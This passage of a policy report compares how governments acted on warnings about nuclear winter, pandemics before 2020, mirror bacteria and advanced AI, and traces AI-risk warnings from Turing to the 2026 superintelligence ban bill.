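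Historians differ on how much nuclear winter influenced policy and debate. Lawrence Badash concluded, as Knoblauch reports, that the theory was plausible but did little to shape policy. *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter* (Rubinson, 2014) argues that it influenced the debate in both the United States and the Soviet Union. These conclusions are compatible, since the theory could have influenced the debate without changing policy much. Rubinson's more surprising evidence comes from the Soviet Union, where dissidents used nuclear winter to criticise their government, which had kept the danger from the public. The authorities prosecuted one of them, Vladimir Brodsky, for "aggravated hooliganism".

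The arms cuts that followed have several other explanations. George Bush credited the American military build-up. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, rejects this and argues from interviews with Reagan's officials that they listened to critics of the arms race. Gorbachev also had good reasons to spend less on weapons, including a weak economy. The treaty he and Reagan signed in December 1987 eliminated a class of missiles but only a few per cent of the two countries' warheads, leaving far more than enough to cause a nuclear winter. The theory may have strengthened Gorbachev's wish for disarmament, but there is little evidence that it determined what the two sides agreed.

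#### The dispute today

Interest in nuclear winter faded after the Cold War and revived in 2007, when researchers began to model smaller wars, such as one between India and Pakistan. Congress requested a new review in legislation for the 2021 financial year. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) sets out four scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. Many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of warheads, more than countries now have.

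The committee did not estimate how much cooling each scenario would cause. The effects depend on which targets countries hit, how much of each city burns, how high the smoke rises, how long it stays there, and how crops and people respond. Each step is uncertain, and the uncertainty accumulates from one to the next. Ross notes that existing studies largely agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet, but disagree about whether enough would get there. The committee recommended that several teams run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results, as climate scientists already do. The comparison could show where the models disagree, but not which is right, because no experiment can reproduce the burning of a hundred modern cities.

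The United Nations is conducting its own study, its first on the subject since 1988. The panel's 21 scientists will report in 2027, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. Pugwash's *NPT side event “Effects of a Nuclear War”* (2026) reports that the panel's chair, Ana María Cetto, told a meeting in April 2026 that scientific findings could help identify practical ways to reduce the risk of war. Countries without nuclear weapons may be the most receptive to such findings. Ross says that the prospect of severe climate disruption was an important reason for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed country has joined.

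### Comparing the three cases

| | Asteroids over 1 km | Ozone loss | Nuclear winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of action | Low: a few hundred million dollars over 25 years | Moderate, with far larger benefits | Very high in the eyes of governments that relied on nuclear weapons for security |
| Opposing interests | Almost none, apart from competing uses of the money | CFC producers, some of which later supported limits | Armed forces, weapons laboratories and rival governments |
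| Visible event | Comet hitting Jupiter in 1994 | None before the spray-can ban; ozone hole in 1985 | None |
| Ready solution | Telescope survey, planned in 1992 | Immediate for spray cans, several years away for other uses | Arms control, but with no agreement on how far to cut |
| Result | Over 96% found | CFCs phased out | Disputed influence, with little change in war plans |

The four factors predict the results well, but three cases are too few to show which matters most. Asteroids had all four in their favour and nuclear winter had none, so an equally good explanation would be that governments deal with problems they find easy. Nuclear winter also had a disadvantage that the table leaves out, because nobody can observe one without a nuclear war, whereas astronomers can count asteroids and chemists can measure ozone.

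Comparisons within each case are more informative because more of the circumstances stay the same. CFCs damage ozone whether they come from spray cans or refrigerators, but the United States banned them only in spray cans, where substitutes were cheap. The ban came seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole, so governments do not always need a visible event before they act. The Spaceguard plan for asteroids was also affordable and had little organised opposition, but it made slow progress until the comet struck Jupiter. A cheap solution may be enough when consumers can apply pressure by changing what they buy, but one that needs public money may have to wait for an event that attracts attention.

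### Two warnings by scientists about their own work

Katja Grace studied two other cases in which scientists warned about research in their own field. She did this for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wanted to know whether the cases held lessons for preparing for advanced AI.

The physicist Leo Szilárd foresaw in the early 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible and could produce an extremely powerful bomb. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises Grace's findings on his attempts to reduce the danger. He secretly patented the chain reaction in 1934, perhaps to keep it hidden or to interest the military, but the patent did neither. He then persuaded other physicists to withhold sensitive results. This worked until Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France declined to suppress a paper on the neutrons released by fission. Its publication prompted several countries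 to start weapons programmes. Withholding results took few resources, but it required every leading laboratory to cooperate.

In 1939 Szilárd and Albert Einstein alerted President Franklin Roosevelt, who set up a committee on uranium. But Grace found that the committee does not seem to be why the American bomb project later sped up. She thinks Szilárd's efforts probably slowed Germany's project, though this may have made little difference because that project was far behind for other reasons.

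In the 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Some feared they might accidentally create new pathogens, such as gut bacteria that cause cancer. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) describes how, in July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for a voluntary pause on some experiments. Scientists everywhere observed it. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules, which the US National Institutes of Health made a condition of funding.

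No disaster had drawn attention to the danger before Asilomar, but a solution was ready and a small group of people could carry it out. The scientists also had strong reasons to act, since they wanted to resume their experiments and avoid government regulation. The danger was immediate, because the experiments were already possible. Grace found little sign that the participants prepared for risks even five years away, so the conference is weak evidence that people will act on distant ones.

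The dangers turned out to be almost non-existent, and experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known this at the time. The rules improved general laboratory safety, but it is much less clear that they would have prevented a catastrophe if the original fear had been correct. Grace imagines that a dangerous organism escapes about once a month and that the precautions halve the rate. This would halve the harm if the organism causes only a brief stomach ache, but would delay the disaster by about a month if a single escape could devastate civilisation.

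## Pandemics before 2020, a threat that was listed but not prepared for

Governments had far more warning of a pandemic than of ozone loss or nuclear winter. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, found that British officials had consistently rated pandemic influenza as the country's most serious civil emergency risk from 2005 until the eve of COVID-19. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, a briefing note told him that the chance of a flu pandemic was about 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century, and that a bad one could kill 750,000 people in Britain. At that rate, the chance of at least one pandemic in ten years is:

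1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26, or 26%

Few catastrophic risks have estimates as high as those for pandemics, or as firmly based on past events. Pandemics therefore show what governments do about a threat they already accept as real.

### The last warnings

In October 2016 more than 950 people from across the British government, the health service, local emergency groups and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. Officials had begun planning it in 2014 but postponed it to deal with the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Participants imagined the seventh week of a pandemic that would infect up to half the population and kill 200,000 to 400,000 people, with a vaccine on order but not yet available.

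Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020), completed in 2017, concluded that Britain's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. The 2011 national strategy referred to some organisations that no longer existed. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that care providers could cope.

The US health department, HHS, ran a similar exercise called Crimson Contagion in August 2019, with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, tourists spread a new influenza virus from China, and officials expected 110 million Americans to fall ill, as HuffPost reported from an account in The New York Times. According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), the department had no means of directing other federal departments and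 would immediately need more than $10 billion in new funding. The country also lacked the factories and raw materials to make enough vaccines, masks and syringes.

In September 2019 the World Bank and the World Health Organization published *A World at Risk* (2019), a report by the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which they had set up the previous year. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Report highlights threat of a respiratory pathogen* (2019) summarises the report. The board warned that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people. It had reviewed what earlier panels recommended after the 2009 influenza pandemic and the Ebola epidemic, and found that governments had carried out many of the recommendations poorly or not at all.

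These last two warnings came too late to test whether governments listen. The official in charge of Crimson Contagion signed his summary of the findings on 9 December 2019, about three weeks before Chinese doctors detected a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. Research can be even slower. In July 2019, 35 specialists met in Cambridge to choose the most important research questions for British biosecurity, including several on pandemics. *80 questions for UK biological security* (Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues, 2021), which lists the chosen questions, was published when COVID-19 had already been spreading for a year. The British record is a better test, because officials there had 14 years to act on their own top-rated risk.

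### The wrong disease

British planners used a "reasonable worst case" for each risk, meaning a severe but plausible version of it. They had two for new infectious diseases in people, and assumed these numbers of deaths:

| Year of assessment | Influenza pandemic | Any other new infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

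By June 2023 Britain had officially recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving COVID-19. That was over a thousand times the 2019 planning figure for a disease other than influenza, but little more than a quarter of the one for influenza. The comparison isn't exact, because lockdowns and vaccines kept the toll down. Still, planners had foreseen a disaster at least this large, but had expected only influenza to cause it.

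The second scenario was based on SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. SARS seldom spread from people without symptoms, which made it easier to contain. Neither scenario covered a coronavirus that spread as easily as influenza. The expert committee behind the SARS scenario had told the health department that an outbreak of such a disease was probable, but that it couldn't estimate the likelihood or impact any more precisely. The department left out this uncertainty and used the SARS figures anyway.

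Planners chose to prepare for influenza, which passes from one person to the next in about three days. That leaves little time to trace contacts, so they assumed the virus would spread whatever they did and concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead. As a result, Britain entered 2020 without a system for mass testing, contact tracing or quarantine, and ministers virtually abandoned the 2011 strategy as soon as they needed it.

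Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that nobody could plan for everything and that her staff lacked the capacity to write several pandemic scenarios. The government relied instead on building general capabilities that it could adapt. That is a sensible approach to unfamiliar threats, but it works only if the capabilities exist. From 2008 to 2019, the national risk assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked for the plan, never received it, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

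### Lessons that nobody carried out

Officials had rehearsed for a coronavirus outbreak in February 2016. In the scenario for Exercise Alice, three patients with MERS, a deadly coronavirus disease first identified in Saudi Arabia, led to 50 cases and about 650 possible contacts. The participants discussed how South Korea had recently quarantined about 17,000 people to stop the same disease. They drew up 12 actions, including a plan to increase testing, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation.

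The health department never assigned the actions to anyone. It partly completed some of them, but not the South Korean paper or the quarantine work. The body that represents English local councils did not learn of the exercise until 2022.

Exercise Cygnus got further. Theresa May, then prime minister, discussed it with colleagues in February 2017, and the government set up a board to improve readiness for pandemic influenza. The board's work was due to finish in early 2018, but in June 2020, more than three years after the exercise, work on 14 of its 22 lessons was still incomplete. The UK government's *About Exercise Cygnus* gives a more favourable account, stating that ministers accepted all the recommendations and that actions on every one had been "taken forward". Both accounts can be true if some of those actions were started but not finished.

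The finished work included a draft emergency law, which officials adapted for the Coronavirus Act of March 2020, and some planning for large numbers of deaths. Work to add capacity in hospitals and care homes was still unfinished. Scotland had completed 14 of the 22 recommendations when the pandemic struck, but it too had yet to expand social care or check that staff's protective masks fitted. The number of completed recommendations can therefore overstate how prepared a country is.

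Several witnesses blamed Operation Yellowhammer, the government's planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. It did take staff away, and the influenza board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. But Hammond had already warned in August 2017 that the health department was giving the programme too few resources, and ministers had missed the first deadline before Yellowhammer peaked. Yellowhammer also brought some benefits, including about 15,000 extra staff and larger stocks of critical medicines.

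Having a programme also reassured people who might otherwise have asked questions. Hancock told the inquiry that he had believed "essentially everything was in hand" because a board was dealing with it. For influenza, British officials had completed the first four of the five steps from warning to protection. They had spotted the threat, accepted it, won ministers' attention and secured a decision, but they failed at the fifth step. They had not properly spotted the threat of a pandemic caused by any other disease.

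The inquiry is unusually strong evidence of what officials knew and did, because it could compel people to produce documents and testify under oath. It is weaker evidence of what better preparation would have achieved. Hallett concludes that Britain would have been far better prepared if officials had applied the lessons of past exercises. That is very likely, but the report doesn't estimate how many lives this would have saved. She also investigated only after a disaster, and some of the people who neglected pandemic planning were dealing with other emergencies at the time. The Cabinet Office had diverted staff to at least 32 of these since 2009.

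### Did the best-prepared countries do better?

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first Global Health Security Index. They scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on related matters such as the strength of their health systems. The United States came first with 83.5, Britain second with 77.9, South Korea ninth with 70.2 and New Zealand 35th with 54.

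Haider and colleagues (2020) found that, across many countries, scores on the index did not correlate with how quickly countries detected COVID-19 or how many people it killed. By the end of 2020 the United States and Britain had each reported more than 1,000 COVID-19 deaths per million people, South Korea fewer than 20 and New Zealand about five. The index did not forecast deaths, and its makers had warned that no country was fully prepared, but many people had reasonably expected high scorers to do well.

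Comparing reported deaths is unfair to high scorers, though. Rich countries tend to score well, but they also have older populations and count deaths more completely. One remedy is to estimate excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) and divide them by the number expected from the country's age structure:

comparative mortality ratio = estimated excess deaths ÷ expected deaths for a population of that age

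Suppose a country with an old population loses 2,000 people per million when its age structure implies 4,000, and a country with a young population loses 1,000 when its age structure implies 500. The older country has twice the death rate, but its ratio of actual to expected deaths is 0.5 and the younger country's is 2, so the older country did much better on this measure.

Ledesma and colleagues (2023) used this method, also adjusting for income, and found that countries with higher scores had lower mortality. Some of the team had worked on the index, which is a reason for some caution, although the adjustments are sensible. But a larger group of researchers, writing in *The Lancet* in 2022, compared 177 countries and territories, adjusted for age and other factors, and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died.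 They found fewer infections where trust in government and in other people was higher.

The two studies measured different outcomes, so neither is conclusive. The index may well separate countries with few laboratories and hospitals from countries with many, but it was a poor guide to which rich countries would do best. Its makers could record that a country had laboratories, but not how soon its leaders would decide to use them.

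### South Korea after MERS

In May 2015 a traveller brought MERS from the Middle East to South Korea, where it spread through hospitals. It infected 186 people and killed 38. The government then added isolation rooms, built up a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly, and created a faster way to approve new tests in an emergency. In January 2020, when the country had only a handful of COVID-19 cases, health officials asked companies to produce tests for the disease. The officials approved the first test on 4 February.

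British officials had studied South Korea's MERS outbreak, knew what the country had done, and had listed some of the right measures in Exercise Alice. But Britain had only a few imported cases and no crisis. The most obvious difference is that South Korea's government and voters had been through a failed response themselves. That supports the view that experience changes policy more than foresight does. Taiwan, which suffered badly from SARS, also introduced travel restrictions, testing and quarantine early in 2020.

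Experience of an earlier epidemic seems to help most when it is recent, and it is not essential. SARS killed 44 people in Canada in 2003 and prompted the government to create a national public health agency, yet Canada reported over 20 times as many COVID-19 deaths per head as South Korea in 2020. New Zealand had no comparable experience but did well, helped by its isolation and an early decision to close its borders.

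Reuters reported in March 2020 that South Korean disease specialists had also held an exercise the previous December, about a hypothetical family who returned from China with an unknown pneumonia. The exercise helped them work out how to test for a new virus. Britain's exercises had identified similar needs, but South Korea already had the people and laboratories to act on the results.

Some of the gap between the two countries also came from choices made during the pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* describes the response of Britain's four governments as repeatedly "too little, too late". Better preparation would have given ministers more options in February 2020, but they would still have had to act in time.

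### What the warnings did achieve

Vaccines are the best evidence that earlier warnings were useful. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for developing vaccines before they are needed, started in January 2017 with $460 million from governments and foundations. Its first targets were MERS and two other known viruses. From late 2018, to prepare for an unknown "Disease X", it also funded "platform" technologies, which developers can adapt to a new virus by changing one component. On 23 January 2020, 12 days after Chinese scientists released the genome of the new coronavirus, CEPI announced funding for three vaccines against it, including Moderna's.

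Ebola explains much of the timing. By 2005, scientists had an experimental Ebola vaccine that protected monkeys, but no company paid for large human trials because there was little prospect of profit. Then the epidemic of 2013 to 2016 killed more than 11,000 people. A trial in Guinea showed in 2015 that the vaccine worked, and it became much easier to argue for funding vaccines before an outbreak. Britain set up its own vaccine network in response to the same epidemic. The network's funding supported a trial of an Oxford MERS vaccine, which used the same platform as Oxford's later COVID-19 vaccine.

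Some of the investment had causes other than Ebola. The US military's research agency, DARPA, awarded Moderna up to $25 million in October 2013, months before anyone identified the West African epidemic, because it wanted a fast way to protect people against unknown diseases. US government scientists studying MERS also learned how to stabilise the spike protein of a coronavirus, a technique that several COVID-19 vaccines used.

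Most of the money seems to have come because of Ebola, while foresight influenced how it was spent. Officials and scientists who expected another epidemic used the sudden interest to fund work on other viruses, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict. Governments might otherwise have spent the money on Ebola alone. Without the outbreak, these officials and scientists would probably have had the same ideas but a much smaller budget.

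These programmes were only part of the reason for the success. Pfizer and BioNTech developed their vaccine without CEPI's money, and the US government committed over $10 billion to COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, far more than anyone had spent on preparing for them. The earlier work probably saved months. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year of use, or more than 1.6 million a month on average, so having them even a few weeks earlier would have been valuable.

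### After 2020

Hallett recommended a wider range of risk scenarios, a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, and published plans for acting on the results. She also wanted governments to keep the core of their testing and tracing systems so they could quickly restore the full systems. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, she had received the governments' responses by January 2025. Britain held a large national exercise, Pegasus, that autumn, and its risk register no longer treats influenza as the only possible cause of a pandemic. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but left the difficult question of how countries would share viruses and the resulting vaccines to a separate annex.

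Other governments' preparations have shrunk. Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness after COVID-19, but it had almost no staff by the spring of 2025. In August 2025 HHS announced that it would wind down 22 projects worth nearly $500 million on mRNA vaccines, the type Moderna and Pfizer used against COVID-19. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026. Britain decided to cut overseas aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027. Research by Britain's vaccine network is funded from the aid budget, so it will have to compete for less money.

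Fading concern, which also appears in the United Nations' risk surveys, may explain some of these cuts, but not the cancelled vaccine projects. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and influenza, although they had greatly reduced deaths from COVID-19. MERS had strengthened support for testing and quarantine in South Korea, but after COVID-19, mRNA vaccines were politically divisive in the United States despite being one of the most effective tools.

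## Mirror bacteria and advanced AI, two warnings about technology not yet built

Mirror bacteria and superintelligent AI could do harm only if people built them, unlike new pandemic viruses, which appear in nature. A warning that persuaded every builder to stop would therefore remove the danger. Scientists have warned about both technologies. No research group is known to be trying to make mirror bacteria any longer, but companies are still competing to build more capable AI.

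### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life almost always uses only one. Its amino acids, which make up proteins, are nearly all left-handed, and its sugars, including those in DNA, are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would be a synthetic organism in which all of these molecules are reversed. Nobody has made one, and according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), evolution could not produce one because it works in small steps and could not reverse all of an organism's molecules at once.

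Other organisms might have little defence against mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, and the viruses that prey on bacteria recognise their targets in the same way. Most antibiotics also depend on molecular handedness. A mirror bacterium might therefore cause fatal infections in people, animals and crops while spreading through the environment with few natural enemies. WHO thinks scientists could probably, with great difficulty, develop drugs and vaccines for people, but not for every other species at risk.

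In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and Belkaid (2024) and 35 co-authors described this danger in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, an article in *Science*, and in a 299-page technical report. They thought someone could build mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years. They urged that nobody build them, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that the danger was much smaller than it looked. Two of them explained in Think Global Health that safeguards might prevent accidents but a malicious group could remove them.

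Two Nobel laureates helped write the warning about mirror bacteria, as did several people who had wanted to make mirror life themselves. One of them was Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*. Scientists who argue against their own research are harder to dismiss than outsiders, because they have something to lose if people believe them.

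Scientists had already given a warning in the same journal in 1992, writing that mirror organisms would have "built-in immunity to attack from normal life" and that anyone hoping to make them should think the matter through first. Ireland (2026) recounts in *Danger in the mirror* that public funders later paid for such work anyway. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that hoped to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders supported related projects.

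Unlike the first warning, the second came with a detailed analysis. It also had many more authors, and the technology was closer. WHO says that nobody thoroughly assessed the risk until building mirror life began to look possible. Progress in the laboratory therefore helped to produce the warning, although the public still had nothing to see.

### From a scientific warning to a funding ban

The warning led to a series of meetings. At a conference in Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless research showed convincingly that it would not be severely dangerous. Biologists had agreed rules for recombinant DNA at Asilomar fifty years earlier. Conferences followed at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June and in Manchester in September. The National Academies also planned a workshop at the request of the Mirror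 Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit organisation that works with the people who wrote the warning.

Not everyone at these events treated a ban as settled. Arizona State University and the University of Nevada, Reno, organised a meeting of more than 125 people. According to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), they discussed how to govern the science as it develops rather than whether it should happen.

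Expert bodies largely backed the warning, though their opinions do not bind laboratories. According to *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025), Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the analysis in 2025 and supported its main findings. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" in a brief on the United Nations University website. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

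Funders have more direct power, because this research is expensive. Several American funders said they would not pay for work aimed at creating mirror life. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, in October 2025. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not adopted an immediate moratorium. He thought they could at least rule out work that leads directly to mirror life, whatever they decided about harder cases.

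The strongest official measure came in July 2026, when the United States Government (2026) prohibited federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which covers experiments that make a biological agent more harmful. It specified in a footnote that this "includes creation of mirror organisms". Institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding and up to five years' eligibility for federal life sciences money. Companies and foundations can still pay for the work, and the government acknowledges in the policy that stopping all such research would require legislation. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a translation of a *Science* news report, no government had passed a law against mirror life.

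The 2024 warning almost certainly explains the footnote on mirror organisms, but not the rest of the policy. President Trump had ordered new rules on gain-of-function research in May 2025, after years of argument over whether a laboratory had caused COVID-19. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presented the result as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. In Kingdon's terms, the policy window opened for another reason, and somebody used it to add mirror organisms. It is hard to see why officials would have mentioned them without the warning, since there had been no accident, no mirror organism existed, and seven years earlier the government had been paying scientists to make one.

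Mirror life still appears to be new to many officials. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, November 2026) explains the basics to policymakers and advisers who "might encounter" the idea in briefings or research proposals.

### Doubts about the danger and the limits

Some scientists think a ban is premature, and the evidence for the danger is uneven. Computer simulations by Fady and a colleague suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. It is less certain that the bacteria would escape the immune system. Sugar chains that help immune systems tell the body's own cells from foreign ones vary in handedness between species, so immune systems may cope with reversed molecules better than assumed in the warning.

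Fady wants laboratories to test how strongly immune cells react to mirror molecules, using experiments that would not bring mirror life any closer. Few warnings of global catastrophe can be checked this way in advance. A strong reaction would weaken much of the case for a ban. Without one, sceptics would have less reason to wait.

The harder dispute is over which research to forbid. Individual mirror molecules cannot reproduce, and some could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. WHO, the UN board and the warning itself all support continuing that research. There is no agreement yet on the steps between a single molecule and a living cell. Some scientists would ban making a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery cells use to make proteins. Others want one for manufacturing drugs outside living cells. Fady said he could accept that use if nobody ever put the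 ribosome into a cell, but that condition would be difficult to enforce.

Ting Zhu, a Chinese biologist whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a hypothetical organism is not a reason to stop such research. Gérard Escher of GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tries to anticipate scientific advances, called for a few clear, narrow limits instead of a broad framework that tries to foresee every danger (GESDA, *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*, 2026).

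Reactions to the American policy show why scientists worry about broad limits. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of dangerous experiments, said that its effects could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would impede work on infectious diseases. These objections concern the whole policy rather than its footnote on mirror organisms, which affects hardly any current research.

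GESDA also asks who funds the warnings. Public funders supported the early research, while philanthropies and networks concerned with existential risk have been associated with the recent campaign. That is a good reason to value reviews by bodies with no stake in the matter, such as the German committee, though it does not make the biological argument wrong.

### Seventy years of warnings about AI

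Warnings about AI began long before anyone could build a dangerous system. In 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing told an audience in Manchester to expect thinking machines to take control eventually. In 1965 I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking, argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so its successors could quickly become far more capable than humans. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that such a system might pursue goals its makers had not intended and resist correction.

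In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for research to keep AI safe and beneficial. Thousands of people signed it, including many leading AI researchers. The letter helped establish a field of research, but governments did little.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. Within days the Future of Life Institute published another letter, asking laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but none of the leading developers did. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI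 researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The British government announced a summit on AI safety a week later. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced AI. Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test advanced models.

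In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went much further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio again signed the statement, as did people as different as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Prince Harry.

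### Which responses were binding

The two warnings have led to very different mixtures of words and rules.

| | Mirror bacteria | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Statements and talks | Asilomar appeal (2025); UNESCO committee's call for a moratorium | Bletchley Declaration (2023); US–China dialogue (2026) |
| Institutes, guidance and promises | British guidance on misuse; some funders' refusal to pay | British and American testing institutes; companies' safety promises |
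| Binding rules | Ban on US federal funding (2026) | EU AI Act (2024); California's SB 53 (2025); US reporting order (2023, revoked 2025) |
| Proposed law | None in any country's statute book or well advanced | US bill to ban superintelligence (2026) |

AI is subject to more binding rules than mirror bacteria, but none of those in the table forbids building more powerful systems, which is what the warnings are about. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". California requires large developers to publish their plans for avoiding catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents.

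President Biden's order of October 2023 made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the federal government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The following month, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris summit, the successor to the one at Bletchley. Britain then renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Testing continued, but the revocation shows how quickly a new government can discard a rule that rests only on an executive order. A new government could discard the American ban on funding mirror organisms in a similar way, because the White House issued it as a policy.

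In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would do roughly what the 2025 statement called for. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal department for AI. It has not become law. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026) objects that the bill would apply to systems already in use. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI is a priority for the next Congress.

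In September 2026, the United States and China also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). This could matter a great deal, because each country's developers cite the other's progress as a reason not to slow down. So far, the agreement doesn't limit either country's development of AI.

### What the public wants

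Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute published a poll in which 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. The institute was campaigning for a prohibition, so its choice of questions deserves some caution, but both polls found majority concern about AI development.

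The Pew Research Center has asked Americans the same question for several years, so its figures are more useful for tracing change. In December 2022, 38% said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. The figure was 52% by August 2023 and 50% in 2025. Concern rose sharply in the months when millions of people first used ChatGPT, then levelled off. The pause letter and the extinction statement appeared in those same months, so the polls do not distinguish the effect of the product from that of the warnings. The question also covers concern about jobs, privacy and misinformation, not only catastrophe.

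Most people polled want AI development slowed, but policy has not slowed it. One likely reason is that agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, and voters who want slower AI can still choose a candidate based on the cost of living. The American government acted on mirror bacteria, although officials had even less public opinion to follow.

### Company interests and present harms

Some critics think that warnings of extinction serve the companies that issue them. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which helps attract investors. Strict rules can also protect large companies, which can afford lawyers and safety tests that small competitors cannot. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress to create an agency that would license powerful models. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team, said later that year that large companies were using fear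 of extinction to get rules that would hurt open-source competitors.

The suspicion is reasonable for company executives, but it explains only part of the warning. Turing and Good had nothing to sell. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely, and Bengio works at a university. Companies have also opposed some of the rules that the warnings were meant to justify. In 2024 OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm. An executive can sincerely believe in a danger and also profit from talking about it, but neither the belief nor the profit shows how large the danger is. A separate complaint, that the warnings drew more developers into AI, concerns the warnings' effects rather than the motives behind them.

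Others object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues answered the 2023 pause letter by pointing to exploited workers, the use of people's work without permission, fake media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They argued that regulators should focus on what companies do now rather than on imagined machines.

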